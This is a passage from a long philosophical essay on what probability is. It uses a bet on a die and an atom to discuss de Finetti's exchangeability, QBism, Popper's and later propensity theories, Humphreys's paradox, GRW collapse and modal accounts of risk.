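The argument gives a reason to follow the rules that Kolmogorov laid down as axioms, but no reason to prefer any particular probabilities that satisfy them. A player who assigns 1/11 to the six and 2/11 to each of the other faces is coherent. To object that nobody who has watched dice should believe this, the friend needs an account of how past throws bear on the next one.

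### Learning from frequencies without believing in chances

De Finetti rejected the usual account, in which each throw of a die has the same unknown chance of a six and a long series of throws reveals it, because he denied that there was any such chance. His alternative was exchangeability, which he worked out between 1928 and 1930, according to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability*. The best-known presentation is de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), a paper based on lectures he gave in Paris.

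A person's credences about a series of throws are exchangeable if they depend only on how many sixes a sequence contains, not on the order of the throws. For example, the person must give "six, other, other" the same credence as "other, other, six".

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Someone who is certain that the throws are independent, with probability 1/6 of a six each time, will still give 1/6 to a six on the next throw after a thousand sixes in a row, and so cannot learn from the results. Exchangeable credences do allow learning. Suppose a person's credence in a six is 1/2 on the first throw, and on the second throw 2/3 if the first was a six and 1/3 if it was not. "Six, other" and "other, six" then each have credence 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6. The credences are exchangeable because the order makes no difference, but the result of the first throw still changes the person's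 credence in a six on the second.

De Finetti proved, in his representation theorem, that anyone whose credences are exchangeable for series of any length will bet exactly like someone who believes in a fixed but unknown chance. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) sketches a short proof in *De Finetti's Gambit*, which works as follows for the die.

1. Treat the *n* throws of interest as the start of a longer series of *N* throws, and suppose that *K* of the *N* are sixes.
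2. Given *K*, exchangeability makes every arrangement of the sixes equally probable. The first *n* throws are therefore like *n* balls that someone draws, without putting them back, from an urn of *N* balls of which *K* are white.
3. The person does not know *K*. Their credence in a particular sequence is an average of the urn probabilities for each possible *K*, weighted by their credence in that *K*.
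4. In a large urn it hardly matters whether one puts the balls back. If a sixth of the balls are white, the probability of drawing two white balls in a row is 0 with 6 balls, 0.0254 with 60 and 0.0275 with 600. If one does put the first ball back, it is always 1/36, or 0.0278.
5. As *N* grows without limit, the share *K*/*N* becomes a number θ between 0 and 1, and the urn probability of a sequence with *s* sixes and *f* other results becomes θ^*s* × (1 − θ)^*f*. The weighted average becomes an integral:

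Credence in the sequence = ∫ θ^*s* (1 − θ)^*f* μ(dθ), with θ running from 0 to 1

Here μ is the weighting over the values of θ, and the person's credences about sequences determine it uniquely. Someone who believes in chance will read θ as the unknown chance of a six and μ as a set of credences about that chance. De Finetti needed neither reading, because the first three steps mention only throws and a person's credences about them. Anyone can count the throws and test the credences with bets. For him μ is a convenient summary of those credences. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Wayne Myrvold have since applied the theorem to people who believe that every possible result occurs.

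### Two people and one die

The person calculates their new credence in a six on the next throw by taking their original credence in the observed sequence followed by a six and dividing it by their original credence in the observed sequence alone. How much the throws change their credence depends on μ, which statisticians call the prior.

A uniform prior spreads its weight evenly over all values of θ. With this prior, the credence in another success after *r* successes in *m* trials is (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Zabell (1989) derives. The uniform prior is the beta distribution Beta(1, 1). Someone with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior behaves as if they had already counted *a* sixes and *b* other results, so someone with a Beta(20, 20) prior starts out much more confident than someone with a uniform prior that sixes and other results are about equally common.

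The following table gives each person's credence in a six on the next throw. It also gives the expected value, based on that credence, of the more generous bet that pays £30 for any other face and still loses £100 on a six.

| Data | Uniform: credence | Uniform: value of bet | Beta(20, 20): credence | Beta(20, 20): value of bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | −£35.00 | 0.500 | −£35.00 |
| 10 sixes in 60 throws | 0.177 | +£6.94 | 0.300 | −£9.00 |
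| 1,000 sixes in 6,000 throws | 0.167 | +£8.32 | 0.169 | +£8.05 |

After 60 throws the two people have seen the same data and disagree about whether to take the bet. After 6,000 they nearly agree, although neither has assumed that the die has a chance of showing a six. (Both priors are odd for anyone who knows that a die has six faces, since they start at 1/2.)

The agreement depends on the priors being reasonably open. With a Beta(20,000, 20,000) prior, a person's credence would still be 0.457 after 6,000 throws. Someone certain from the start that θ is 1/2 would never change their credence. Appleby accepts that a person who insists that a coin is fair after a thousand heads in a row is not being inconsistent. Any irrationality would lie in their prior.

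Agreement also depends on which throws people regard as exchangeable. In the invented records for the die, this player threw 16 sixes in 200 throws, against 1,000 in 6,000 for everyone. A person who regards all the throws as exchangeable will use the figures for everyone. Another may regard this player's throws as exchangeable only with one another, a weaker symmetry known as partial exchangeability. The reference class problem thus becomes the problem of deciding which throws to consider alike. De Finetti did not think the physical symmetry of the die could settle this. In the part of his preface reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, he wrote that a symmetry matters to a person's probabilities only if that person considers it a reason to make them equal.

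A rational person's credences are probably not exchangeable, though. Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, imagines a coin that lands heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for its first 20 tosses. Most people would expect heads next. They would not expect heads after a jumbled sequence of ten heads and ten tails, but exchangeability requires the same credence in heads in both cases. Schwarz suggests dividing one's credence between a limited number of regular patterns and everything else, and applying the theorem to everything else.

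Schwarz's longer paper also argues that finite minds need symmetry. Fifty coin tosses have more than 10^15 possible sequences, far too many for a brain to store a separate credence for each. A beta distribution takes only two numbers, and updating it after a toss means adding 1 to one of them. This plausibly explains why people reason as if there were chances, but it gives less reason to think that a perfectly rational person would.

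### Appleby's case for the single case

Statisticians who estimate a probability from a series of trials assume that it was the same on every trial. De Finetti saw in 1933 that frequentists cannot explain this assumption, because for them a single trial has no probability that could stay the same. Appleby illustrates the problem with practical examples. If someone tossed a coin in several visibly different ways without recording which way was used when, the experiment would be useless, because the probability might have varied from toss to toss. Pollsters have a similar difficulty choosing people who each have the same probability of supporting a given party.

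Appleby argues that the single case is just as unavoidable in prediction: "Every probability is a single-case probability at the point of empirical application." In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the probability that the share of heads falls outside 48 to 52 per cent is less than one in ten thousand. A frequentist who concludes that this will not happen is relying on a low probability for one event, this particular run of tosses. A patient deciding whether to accept an operation that may cause brain damage must also rely on a probability for one event.

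This is a strong argument against frequentism, but it does not by itself show that single-case probabilities are beliefs. As Appleby recognises, a propensity, if such things exist, could also be the same on every toss. The case for an epistemic reading rests on the further argument that nobody can infer a probability from data without prior assumptions. Appleby imagines machines that should each display a random 20-digit number, but faulty ones display only numbers beginning with ten zeros. If a machine displays such a number, a buyer will suspect a fault. But if the manufacturer made 10^20 machines and only one was faulty, the suspicion is almost certainly wrong, so the buyer has to guess how common the fault is. That is a good reason to think our *estimates* of probabilities are partly judgement, but estimates of distances also rest on assumptions, and few people conclude that distances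 are beliefs.

Appleby appeals to what someone could *reasonably* expect, as with Alice's lottery ticket. This standard is also stricter than de Finetti's, which requires only that a person's credences be consistent with one another.

### Spiegelhalter's essay and Costa's reply

In a December 2024 essay in Nature, Spiegelhalter applies de Finetti's view to everyday statistics. He argues that any practical probability depends on judgement, and that in most cases there is no true probability to estimate. One of his examples is the British RECOVERY trial, which enrolled more than 6,000 hospital patients with COVID-19 and randomly selected some to receive the steroid dexamethasone. Among those on ventilators, the daily risk of death was 29 per cent lower with the drug. If the drug made no difference, the calculated probability of such an extreme result was 0.0001. That calculation assumes that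 patients' outcomes were independent and that everyone in the same group had the same probability of surviving 28 days. Spiegelhalter says that neither assumption was true, but that the effect was large enough for the conclusion to hold anyway.

Spiegelhalter exempts the quantum world. He also grants that dice, roulette wheels, shuffled cards, gases and the inheritance of genes are so complex and so repeatable that it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability, which he calls pseudo-objective. The friend's 1/6 is therefore an exception whether the bet is on a die or an atom. Spiegelhalter's case is much stronger for a heart attack or a football match.

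He ends by saying that probability probably does not exist in our everyday world, but that it is often useful to act as if it did. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, objects that this turns probability into a convenient fiction. On Costa's reading, de Finetti denied only that probabilities belong to the world. They are real as coherent degrees of belief, and anyone who wants to avoid incoherence must follow their rules.

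Costa is right about the slogan, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Spiegelhalter's "as if" comes straight from the representation theorem, and he recommends acting as if there were an underlying chance, not a degree of belief. De Finetti said something similar in the preface, where he called the objective definitions of probability useless on their own but "useful and good as valid auxiliary devices" within the subjective theory. Costa also warns against confusing de Finetti with the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes held that two rational people with the same information should ideally have the same probabilities, while de Finetti would have let the two people with different priors disagree.

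### Quantum probabilities as beliefs

Some physicists reject Spiegelhalter's quantum exception. Caves, Fuchs and Schack argue in *Subjective probability and quantum certainty* that every probability in quantum theory is someone's degree of belief. Their approach developed into QBism, originally short for Quantum Bayesianism.

Caves and colleagues distinguish sharply between facts and probabilities. "This atom will decay in the next five minutes" is true or false. They think it is a mistake to treat "The probability that it will is 0.3" like "This ruler is 0.3 metres long". One can measure the ruler's length, whereas repeated trials with atoms yield only a frequency.

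A natural objection is that physicists can prepare many atoms in the same quantum state, and that this state fixes the probabilities. Caves and colleagues answer that the preparing apparatus is itself a quantum system. They describe a device that leaves a particle in whatever state part of the apparatus was in beforehand. To know what comes out, one must assign a state to the apparatus, and they regard that assignment as a belief too. They acknowledge that this will not persuade an opponent who thinks the apparatus also has an objective state, so they add an argument that such objective certainty would conflict with locality, the principle that what is done in one place does not instantly affect distant things.

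QBists treat even a probability of 1 as a degree of belief. Fuchs and Stacey (2025), in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, compare it to a person's complete confidence that their partner will never cheat. The partner may still cheat, and an experimenter who is certain of a "yes" may still get a "no". QBists also regard quantum states as beliefs, including the lowest-energy state of hydrogen in intergalactic space.

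On this view the Born rule is a standard for keeping one's credences consistent, not a description of how nature behaves. Fuchs and Stacey illustrate it with a particle whose spin an experimenter can measure along any direction, getting "up" or "down". Suppose the experimenter's credence in "up" is 0.8 along the *x* axis, 0.5 along *y* and 0.9 along *z*. By the Born rule, the credence for the direction midway between *x* and *z* must be 0.995. If that seems absurd, the experimenter should revise some of the four numbers, but the rule does not specify which. The rule also forbids a credence of 0.9 in "up" along all three axes, although an ordinary Dutch book argument would not exclude it. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) calls such restrictions extra coherence relations that a gambler ought to respect.

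Breaking these extra rules is a different kind of mistake from exposing oneself to a Dutch book, since logic alone does not guarantee that it leads to a loss. Fuchs and Stacey say the inconsistency is between the person's wish to flourish and what the world is actually like. If the Born rule is good advice because of what the world is like, then it has a physical basis, even if no single probability describes that basis. A player who bets on an atom can hold that 1/6 is only a belief and still think that, because of what the world is like, people do better when their beliefs fit together in this way.

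### Being wrong about a half-life

It seems that physicists can be wrong about probabilities. Gillies says that the probability that an atom of some uranium isotope will decay within a year looks as objective as the isotope's mass. Ramsey was willing to allow a second, objective kind of probability for such cases, but de Finetti was not. Schwarz imagines two scientists who have seen the same data but had very different priors. One writes in a textbook that the half-life of radium-227 is 42 seconds, and the other that it is 42 years. Measurements put it at about 42 minutes, and most people would say that both textbooks are wrong, whatever the scientists' priors.

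Subjectivists usually answer that people with different priors converge as they see more data, as the two people with the die did. The second scientist would need a very strange prior to hold the same opinion after watching radium-227 for a day, and would lose a great deal of money, like the porter's rivals. But a strange prior is still coherent, and de Finetti had no other standard for rejecting it.

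Schwarz's reply goes further by extending a person's credences to cover statements about chances as well as outcomes. The person can then say that the half-life might differ from their best estimate and that it would not change if people's beliefs did. Schwarz suggests that strange priors are irrational. His account preserves most of what physicists say about half-lives, but it needs an objective standard for priors, which de Finetti did not accept. Schwarz still considers the reality of chances an illusion.

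He also argues that believers in chance face their own problem. Suppose God sets a dial for the chance of heads and then separately chooses the result of every toss. Unless the dial is at 0 or 1, any results are possible at any setting, so it is puzzling how we could learn anything about the dial from the results. Believers in chance have to add a rule connecting the two, such as David Lewis's Principal Principle, by which someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to it. A subjectivist whose credences are exchangeable can derive the same way of learning from data without assuming that chances exist.

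That is an advantage, but it does not answer the original objection where data are scarce. Two physicists with different priors could reasonably infer different half-lives from the few recorded decays of oganesson. If nobody ever made another atom of it, a believer in chance would say that one of them might still be closer to the truth, while de Finetti would have to say that there was no remaining fact about which either could be wrong.

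## Propensity theories, from Popper to the present

Two physicists could disagree about the half-life of oganesson even if nobody ever made another atom of it. If one of them can be right, something must make that physicist right. Propensity theorists think it is a property of the atom in its surroundings. They compare this property to solubility. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never leaves a sealed jar, and "soluble" describes the sugar, not a series of dissolvings. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. A propensity is a disposition that comes in degrees, a stronger or weaker tendency towards a certain outcome. The word is much older than the theory, and in *Propensity Representations of Probability*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1987) quotes a question from 1660 about why some plants have "a propensity of sending forth roots".

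A propensity theorist can accept every step of the bare argument. The argument threatens the friend's remark only if every physical fact about a throw has to be something that happened in it, and propensity theorists see no reason to assume that. For them, the probability of 1/6 belonged to the set-up when the player took the bet, and it would have been the same if the die had then shown a six. The past tense in "the bet was risky" is no longer awkward either, because the friend is describing the situation before the throw, and the £10 is irrelevant to that.

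### Popper's few fair throws

The philosopher of science Karl Popper was a frequentist for many years, until about 1953. He wrote his main argument in the 1950s and published part of it in 1957. The full version is in *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996).

1. Long experience with a loaded die shows that it lands six in 1/4 of throws.
2. Someone makes a very long series of throws with this die but slips in two or three throws of a fair one. So few throws cannot affect the frequency in the series, which is still 1/4.
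3. If the probability of a six on a throw is the frequency in the series that contains it, the probability for each fair throw is 1/4. But everyone would say it is 1/6.
4. The frequentist may reply that the fair throws form a class of their own. If there are three of them, though, the frequency of sixes in that class is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and cannot be 1/6.
5. To get 1/6, the frequentist has to use a long series of throws with the fair die, which perhaps nobody ever makes. The reason for choosing this imaginary series over the real one is that the same kind of die, thrown in the same way, would produce it.
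6. The frequentist is now admitting only series that a fixed set of "generating conditions" would produce. The probability depends on those conditions, so a single event can have one "even though it may occur only once".

In the bet on the die, the expected loss would depend on the choice of series. It is £17.50 if the probability is 1/4 and £8.33 if the probability is 1/6.

A frequentist can accept the fifth step without becoming a propensity theorist, though Popper thought that anyone who accepts it has unknowingly become one. Vervoort, like Popper, ties probabilities to repeatable conditions, but he uses the conditions only to pick out the series whose frequency is the probability. The conditions matter more when they never produce a long series. If someone throws an unusually shaped die three times and then loses it, there is no long series of throws to have a frequency, and the die and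 the manner of throwing are the only physical things left for the probability to belong to.

Popper used the same example against people who take probabilities to be credences. Suppose a gambler knows that the series contains a few fair throws but not which ones. It is reasonable for the gambler to bet on every throw at odds close to 1/4, but the gambler will still say that the probability of a six on the fair throws is 1/6. Popper concluded that "probability" cannot mean a reasonable betting ratio given what one knows. This part of the argument is weak, because de Finetti could say that the gambler has a credence of about 1/4 in a six, and a credence of 1/6 on the supposition that the throw is one of the fair ones.

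Popper thought that a propensity belongs to the whole experimental arrangement rather than to the die itself. A penny tossed onto soft sand or mud may come to rest on its edge, so heads and tails are both less probable there than on a tennis court. Von Mises had compared the probability of a six to a die's weight, but Popper compared propensities to Newtonian forces, which involve at least two bodies.

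### What the two-slit experiment added

Popper's original motive came from quantum physics. In the two-slit experiment, a source sends particles one at a time towards a barrier with two narrow slits, and a screen behind the barrier records where each one lands. Some places on the screen receive particles when either slit is open alone but none when both are open, so the pattern with both slits open is not the sum of the two single-slit patterns.

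Quantum theory explains this by adding amplitudes before squaring them. Suppose the amplitude for reaching a certain spot is 0.1 through the left slit and −0.1 through the right. With only one slit open, whichever it is, the probability of landing there is 0.01. With both open, the amplitudes cancel and the probability is 0, although adding the two probabilities would give 0.02. At a spot where both amplitudes are 0.1, the probability with both slits open is 0.04.

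Opening a slit thus changes the probabilities for each particle, even when it travels alone. Popper concluded from this that probabilities were physically real. In a 1959 passage quoted in *Analysis of classical and quantum mechanical concepts of probability* (2024), he described them as "abstract relational properties of the physical situation" that could influence results and even interfere with one another. He called the experiment something like a crucial test between his view and the frequency theory.

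Suppes (1974), in *Popper's Analysis of Probability in Quantum Mechanics*, could not see how the two-slit experiment decided between the propensity and frequency interpretations, and he seems to have been right. A frequentist can say that opening a slit changes the experiment, and that different experiments produce series with different frequencies. Moreover, the cancellation is between amplitudes, which, unlike probabilities, can be negative. The experiment does support Popper's claim that probabilities depend on the whole arrangement, but von Mises had no reason to deny that.

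Peter Milne has used the two-slit experiment against Popper. Neal Grossman has raised another objection, based on the difference between a superposition, in which amplitudes can cancel, and a mixture, in which only probabilities add. Mauricio Suárez (2004), in *On Quantum Propensities*, answers both critics by changing the theory. He holds that a quantum system has its propensities whatever apparatus is used to test them, and that only how they are displayed depends on the apparatus. This moves the propensity from the arrangement back to the particle, although Popper had denied that it belonged to the particle.

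Physicists took little notice of Popper's propensity theory at first. According to Del Santo's *Karl Popper's Forgotten Role in the Quantum Debate* (2018), Popper missed the April 1957 symposium in Bristol where the theory was first presented publicly, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend read his paper for him. Popper did not fully apply the theory to quantum mechanics until 1967.

### One throw or many

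Popper was inconsistent about what propensities are tendencies to produce. In some passages he says that the generating conditions tend to produce series with certain frequencies, and in others that the probability is a property of the single event. Gillies later distinguished single-case propensities, which are tendencies to produce a particular result on a particular occasion, from long-run propensities, which are tendencies of repeatable conditions to produce certain frequencies over many repetitions.

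*Remarks on the use of objective probabilities in Bell-CHSH inequalities* (2022) explains that the conditions in a single-case theory must include everything in the world that bears on a particular toss, whereas a long-run theory can leave things out. Suppose a machine picks either a fair die or Popper's loaded one, with equal probability, and throws it. Over many throws, the frequency of sixes will be about 5/24, halfway between 1/6 and 1/4, which is a valid long-run propensity of the machine. But once the machine has picked a die, the single-case propensity of a six is either 1/6 or 1/4, so a description of the set-up that omits which die was picked gives the wrong number.

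In his last years Popper adopted a single-case theory, which his former assistant David Miller developed. For them, a propensity depends on the complete state of the world at the time. For James Fetzer, it depends only on the conditions that are causally relevant to the outcome. Either way, nobody has to choose a reference class, since only one full description fits the occasion. But the complete state of the world never recurs, so nobody can test Miller's propensities by repeating the trial. Fetzer's conditions could recur, but an experimenter can hardly be sure of having listed them all.

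The British philosopher D. H. Mellor gave a different account in *The Matter of Chance* (1971). He distinguished a thing's propensity from the chances that display it. A glass is fragile all the time and displays its fragility by breaking when someone drops it. Similarly, a die has a lasting propensity, which it displays whenever someone throws it. The display is the 1/6 chance of each face, not the face that comes up. Because these chances are the same on every throw, the same disposition always has the same display, which removes an awkward feature of the comparison with sugar. But no one can see a chance of 1/6 as they can see a glass break, and that chance is exactly what the bare argument put in doubt.

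Gillies prefers long-run propensities. He thinks that single-case theories make probability a matter of metaphysics instead of science because they are hard to test. In his view, objective probabilities belong only to repeatable conditions, and a probability for one event is a credence, though one that people can sensibly base on an objective probability. This is close to von Mises's view, but for Gillies the conditions have their propensity even if nobody repeats them. He can therefore say that oganesson has a half-life even without a long series of decays.

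However, a long-run propensity need not produce the corresponding frequency, even in the long run. *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* objects that repeated throws of a fair die can produce any sequence, so nobody can define a probability as the frequency that the conditions *would* produce. The natural repair is to say that they would very probably produce a frequency close to 1/6. But a run of 600 throws is a single occurrence of a longer experiment, and a high probability for that one occurrence looks very much like a single-case propensity. Gillies responds by adopting a rule of testing, under which statisticians treat a hypothesis as refuted when the results are improbable enough. Statisticians do follow this rule, but it governs how people judge hypotheses and doesn't explain what the conditions tend to do.

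The theories give different verdicts on the friend's remark:

| Theory | What has the propensity | Bet on the atom, on the textbook reading of quantum theory | Bet on the die, in a deterministic world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later Popper, Miller, Fetzer | The full situation on one occasion | Risky: the chance of losing was 1/6 | Not risky: the chance of losing was 0 |
| Mellor | The atom or die, which displays it in the chances on each trial | Risky: the chance of losing was 1/6 | Not risky: there was no chance between 0 and 1 to display it |
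| Gillies | Repeatable conditions | A kind of bet that loses money in the long run | A kind of bet that loses money in the long run |

The chance of a six also depends on when it is assessed. If the world is not deterministic, and tiny random events in the player's nerves and muscles can affect the throw, the chance may have been close to 1/6 when the player accepted the bet and close to 0 once the die was in the air. The friend's remark would then be true, because the relevant chance is the one at the time of the decision. In a deterministic world, the chance was already 0 when the player accepted.

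Mellor stated this consequence clearly: "If propensities are ever displayed, determinism is false." Suppes (1987) quotes this sentence in *Some Further Remarks on Propensity* and disagrees with it. His counterexample is a problem in classical mechanics about three bodies attracting one another, one of them too light to affect the other two. The motion is deterministic, yet the right starting conditions can make it generate any random sequence, with any desired frequency. This shows that a deterministic system can have a stable frequency for a physical reason. But given the system's exact starting conditions, the next result is certain, so the example supports a long-run propensity and not a chance of 1/6 on one occasion.

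Suppes called the dispute between single-case and long-run theories a red herring. A scientist can use a propensity theory to predict either one event or the frequency in a long series, and Suppes thought that how to test those predictions was a question for statistics, not for the foundations of probability. He admitted that this treatment was brief and "not fully satisfactory". He had also written, in his companion paper of the same year, that the single case was a real reason to abandon the frequency theory and that we should regard the propensities of single events as primary.

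Suppes's advice is sound for a working scientist, because a statistician could not test whether the 1/6 for a die is a single-case or a long-run propensity. The data would be the same either way. But the friend and the player are arguing about whether this bet was risky, not about how to test anything. If the world is deterministic, Miller and Gillies have to answer that question differently.

### A law with chance in it

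Single-case propensities would be easier to believe in if a physical theory needed them. In 1986 the physicists GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed such a theory. They started from a gap in textbook quantum theory, which had no exact rule for what counts as a measurement. In the textbook theory, amplitudes usually change smoothly and deterministically but "collapse" to a single result when someone makes a measurement.

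The GRW theory, named after Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, includes collapses but gives measurement no special role. Every particle, at every moment, has the same small probability per second of a spontaneous collapse, which concentrates its amplitudes in a region about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide. The location of that region is also random, with probabilities very close to those of the Born rule. Between collapses, the amplitudes change deterministically, as in standard quantum mechanics.

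The theory must specify a rate of collapse, and its inventors suggested about 10^−16 per second for each particle. At that rate, a single particle collapses about once in 300 million years, so experiments on a few particles would almost never reveal the effect. But a sixth of a gram of matter contains about 10^23 protons and neutrons, and about ten million of them collapse every second. If a pointer of that mass were in a combination of two positions, the collapse of any one particle would settle the whole pointer's position, because the positions of its particles are linked. The probability that the combination would last even a millionth of a second is about 1 in 22,000.

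In this theory, a single-case probability follows directly from a law. If the player loses £100 when a particular particle collapses within the next 58 million years, the probability of losing is 1/6. That figure does not depend on anybody's knowledge, and someone who knew the complete state of the world could not improve on it. Physicists can also be wrong about the rate. Collapses would slightly shake and warm ordinary matter, and physicists who have looked for these effects have set upper limits on how often collapses occur.

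A frequentist would read the law's collapse rate as the frequency of collapses among all particles, and a subjectivist would read it as a recommended credence, so the law need not describe a propensity. Deutsch rejects such laws because he thinks a probability in a law has no factual content.

*Spontaneous Unitarity Violation and Quantum State Reduction* (2025) reports an argument by the philosopher Shanks that single-case propensities are also hard to reconcile with relativity. Some pairs of particles always give opposite results, "up" for one and "down" for the other. Before any measurement, each particle has a probability of 1/2 of giving "up". When someone measures one, the probability for its distant partner becomes 0 or 1. If that probability is a physical property of the partner, it must change at some moment. But in relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which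 distant events are simultaneous, and so about when the change happened. De Finetti's view would avoid this problem because it treats the probability as a person's credence, which changes only when that person learns the result.

### Humphreys's paradox

In 1985 the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that propensities cannot be probabilities because they don't obey the rules of probability. In his example, a source emits a photon, a particle of light, towards a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. Suppose the photon has a propensity of 0.8 to reach the mirror and, if it gets there, a propensity of 0.5 to pass through. A photon that misses the mirror cannot pass through it, so the probability that the photon passes through is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

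Probability theory allows one to ask the question in reverse. Given that the photon passed through the mirror, how probable is it that it reached the mirror? Bayes's theorem gives the answer:

P(reached | passed) = P(passed | reached) × P(reached) / P(passed) = 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 1

A photon cannot pass through a mirror without reaching it, so the probability that it reached the mirror, given that it passed through, is 1. But a propensity is a tendency to bring something about. Whether the photon passes through depends on events after it arrives, and those events can't change its tendency to arrive. So the propensity to reach the mirror should be 0.8 whether or not the photon later passes through, which contradicts the value of 1.

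Keeping the probability of having reached the mirror at 0.8 whether or not the photon passes through has absurd consequences. The two events would then be independent, and by the ordinary rules of probability, reaching the mirror would make no difference to the probability of passing through. A photon that missed the mirror would therefore have a 0.4 probability of passing through it.

Humphreys concluded that the standard theory of probability is not the correct theory of chance. In a later paper, *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, he wrote that one might "doubt whether such an inverse propensity exists". *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities* (1996) separates that doubt from the question of whether a propensity can consistently obey theorems that reverse the order of events.

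Suárez argues in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories* that a variant of the paradox affects even Gillies's long-run theory, because Gillies identifies propensities with probabilities. The frequencies alone seem to pose no problem for a long-run theory. Out of 1,000 photons, about 800 reach the mirror and 400 pass through. All of those 400 are among the 800, so the proportion of photons passing through that had reached the mirror is 1, and nothing has to act backwards in time. But a long-run propensity is still supposed to be a tendency of some conditions to *produce* a frequency. If "the photon passed through" describes the conditions, it is hard to see how they could produce earlier arrivals at the mirror, however often someone repeats them.

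Schwarz has a simpler reply, which is to attribute the propensity to the whole set-up, the source and the mirror together. The set-up has a propensity of 0.4 to produce a photon that reaches the mirror and passes through, and the same propensity to produce one that passes through. The conditional probability that a photon reached the mirror, given that it passed through, is just the ratio of these two numbers, which is 1. It is not a tendency of the later event to cause the earlier one. Similarly, the probability that a die shows two, given that it shows an even number, is 1/3, but nobody thinks that evenness has a one-in-three tendency to cause a two.

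This removes the formal contradiction, but it means that not every conditional probability P(A | B) can be a tendency of B to produce A. Some are only ratios of tendencies, and a propensity theorist has to say which ones. The friend's remark doesn't raise this problem, because the 1/6 is a forward tendency of the die and the throw, or of the atom in its trap.

Suppes accepted Humphreys's argument but not the conclusion. He had never supposed that propensities obeyed the laws of probability. A gas has a temperature because of what its molecules do, although no single molecule has one, and he thought that probabilities arise in the same way from propensities that are not themselves probabilities. In one of his examples, from psychology, the strength of a person's inclination towards each option can be any positive number. If two options have strengths 2 and 1, the probabilities of choosing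 them are 2/3 and 1/3. Adding another option of strength 1 changes the probabilities to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 but does not change the original strengths.

Suárez also denies that propensities are probabilities. *Propensities and pragmatism* attributes the paradox to identifying the two and recommends going back to Peirce's ideas about probabilistic dispositions. Suárez's book *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling* distinguishes propensities, chances and frequencies. A system's propensities determine which outcomes are possible, a chance function gives each possible outcome a single-case chance, and frequencies are what experimenters record. This avoids the paradox, since the propensity is no longer a number that Bayes's theorem could reverse. But on this account the friend's 1/6 is a chance and not a propensity, so the appeal to dispositions does not by itself explain what the 1/6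 is. Suárez adds that how one describes the system, and therefore which chances one assigns, depends partly on judgement and on the purpose of the inquiry.

### Is a propensity more than a name?

Critics have long suspected that "propensity" only renames the problem. Popper imagined a frequentist who objects that the theory adds nothing except a new word and the image of an urge. Popper replied that people had once dismissed Newton's forces in the same way. He thought the idea of force was useful because it directed attention to an unobservable reality that explained observable accelerations, and that propensities similarly explained observable frequencies.

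The philosopher Clark Glymour has sharpened the objection. He argues that science describes what happens, what will happen and what would happen in other circumstances, but a probability between 0 and 1 describes none of these. Calling the probability a disposition doesn't help. To call sugar soluble is to say that it would dissolve in water, and to call a wire live is to say that it would shock someone who touched it. But to say that a die has a propensity of 1/6 to land six is not to say what it would do if someone threw it. It might or might not land six, and we knew that without mentioning propensities.

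Suppes made a related complaint in 1974. Newtonian forces obey laws of their own. They add as vectors, and the forces two particles exert on each other are equal, opposite and directed along the line between them. Suppes could find no laws that propensities obey apart from the axioms of probability, and without such laws Popper's comparison with forces is only an analogy.

Thirteen years later Suppes tried to supply a law himself, for radioactive decay. He divided time into equal periods and assumed that an atom which has survived so far always has the same propensity to decay in the next period as it had in the first. From this assumption and the usual rules he proved that the probability of decay in the *n*th period must be

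*p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

for some fixed number *p*. If each period lasts 0.263 half-lives, *p* is 1/6, and the probabilities of decay in the first three periods are 0.167, 0.139 and 0.116. The theorem leaves *p* open, and Suppes considered this an advantage, because physicists have to find its value for each substance by experiment.

The assumption has content, since it means that atoms, unlike people and light bulbs, do not age. But it is a claim about how probabilities for different periods compare, and a subjectivist could adopt it as a pattern for credences. Suppes conceded that this analysis of propensity stayed rather close to the analysis of probability.

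Nuclear physics gives a better answer to Suppes's complaint. In 1928 George Gamow, and independently Ronald Gurney and Edward Condon, used quantum theory to explain why some nuclei that emit alpha particles last so much longer than others. The rate of decay depends very steeply on the energy of the particle. Thorium-232 emits alpha particles with an energy of about 4.0 million electronvolts and has a half-life of 14 billion years. For polonium-212, the energy is about 8.8 million electronvolts, a little more than twice as high, and the half-life is 0.3 millionths of a second, shorter by a factor of about 10^24. So physical law connects an atom's tendency to decay with other things physicists can measure, as Suppes had asked.

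This answers the charge that the word "propensity" is empty, but not all of Glymour's objection. The law connects energies with decay rates, and a decay rate is still a probability per second. Someone who doubts that a probability of 1/6 describes one atom will have the same doubt about the rate. Calling the property a propensity also doesn't explain why it should guide betting. If a die has some physical property of strength 1/6, a player still needs a reason to be 1/6 confident of a six.

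### Losing could easily have happened

The friend may have been talking about risk in a modal sense rather than probability. On the modal account, which Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard developed, a bad outcome is risky if it could easily have happened. Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, defines this using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. An undesirable event is risky if it happens in some close possible world, meaning one that differs little from the actual world.

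This works well for the die. If the player's wrist had turned very slightly further, the die would have shown a six. The friend's remark is therefore a true statement about the physical world, even if every throw is deterministic and nobody ever throws the die again. It would have been false if the die had been so heavily weighted that only an extraordinary throw could produce a six. The £10 doesn't refute the remark, because a six could easily have happened even though it didn't.

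An event can have a high modal risk but a low probability. In an example of Pritchard's, people must enter a lottery whose winner will be tortured. Any ticket could easily be drawn, however many there are, so the modal risk of winning is high, even though the probability of winning approaches zero as the number of tickets grows.

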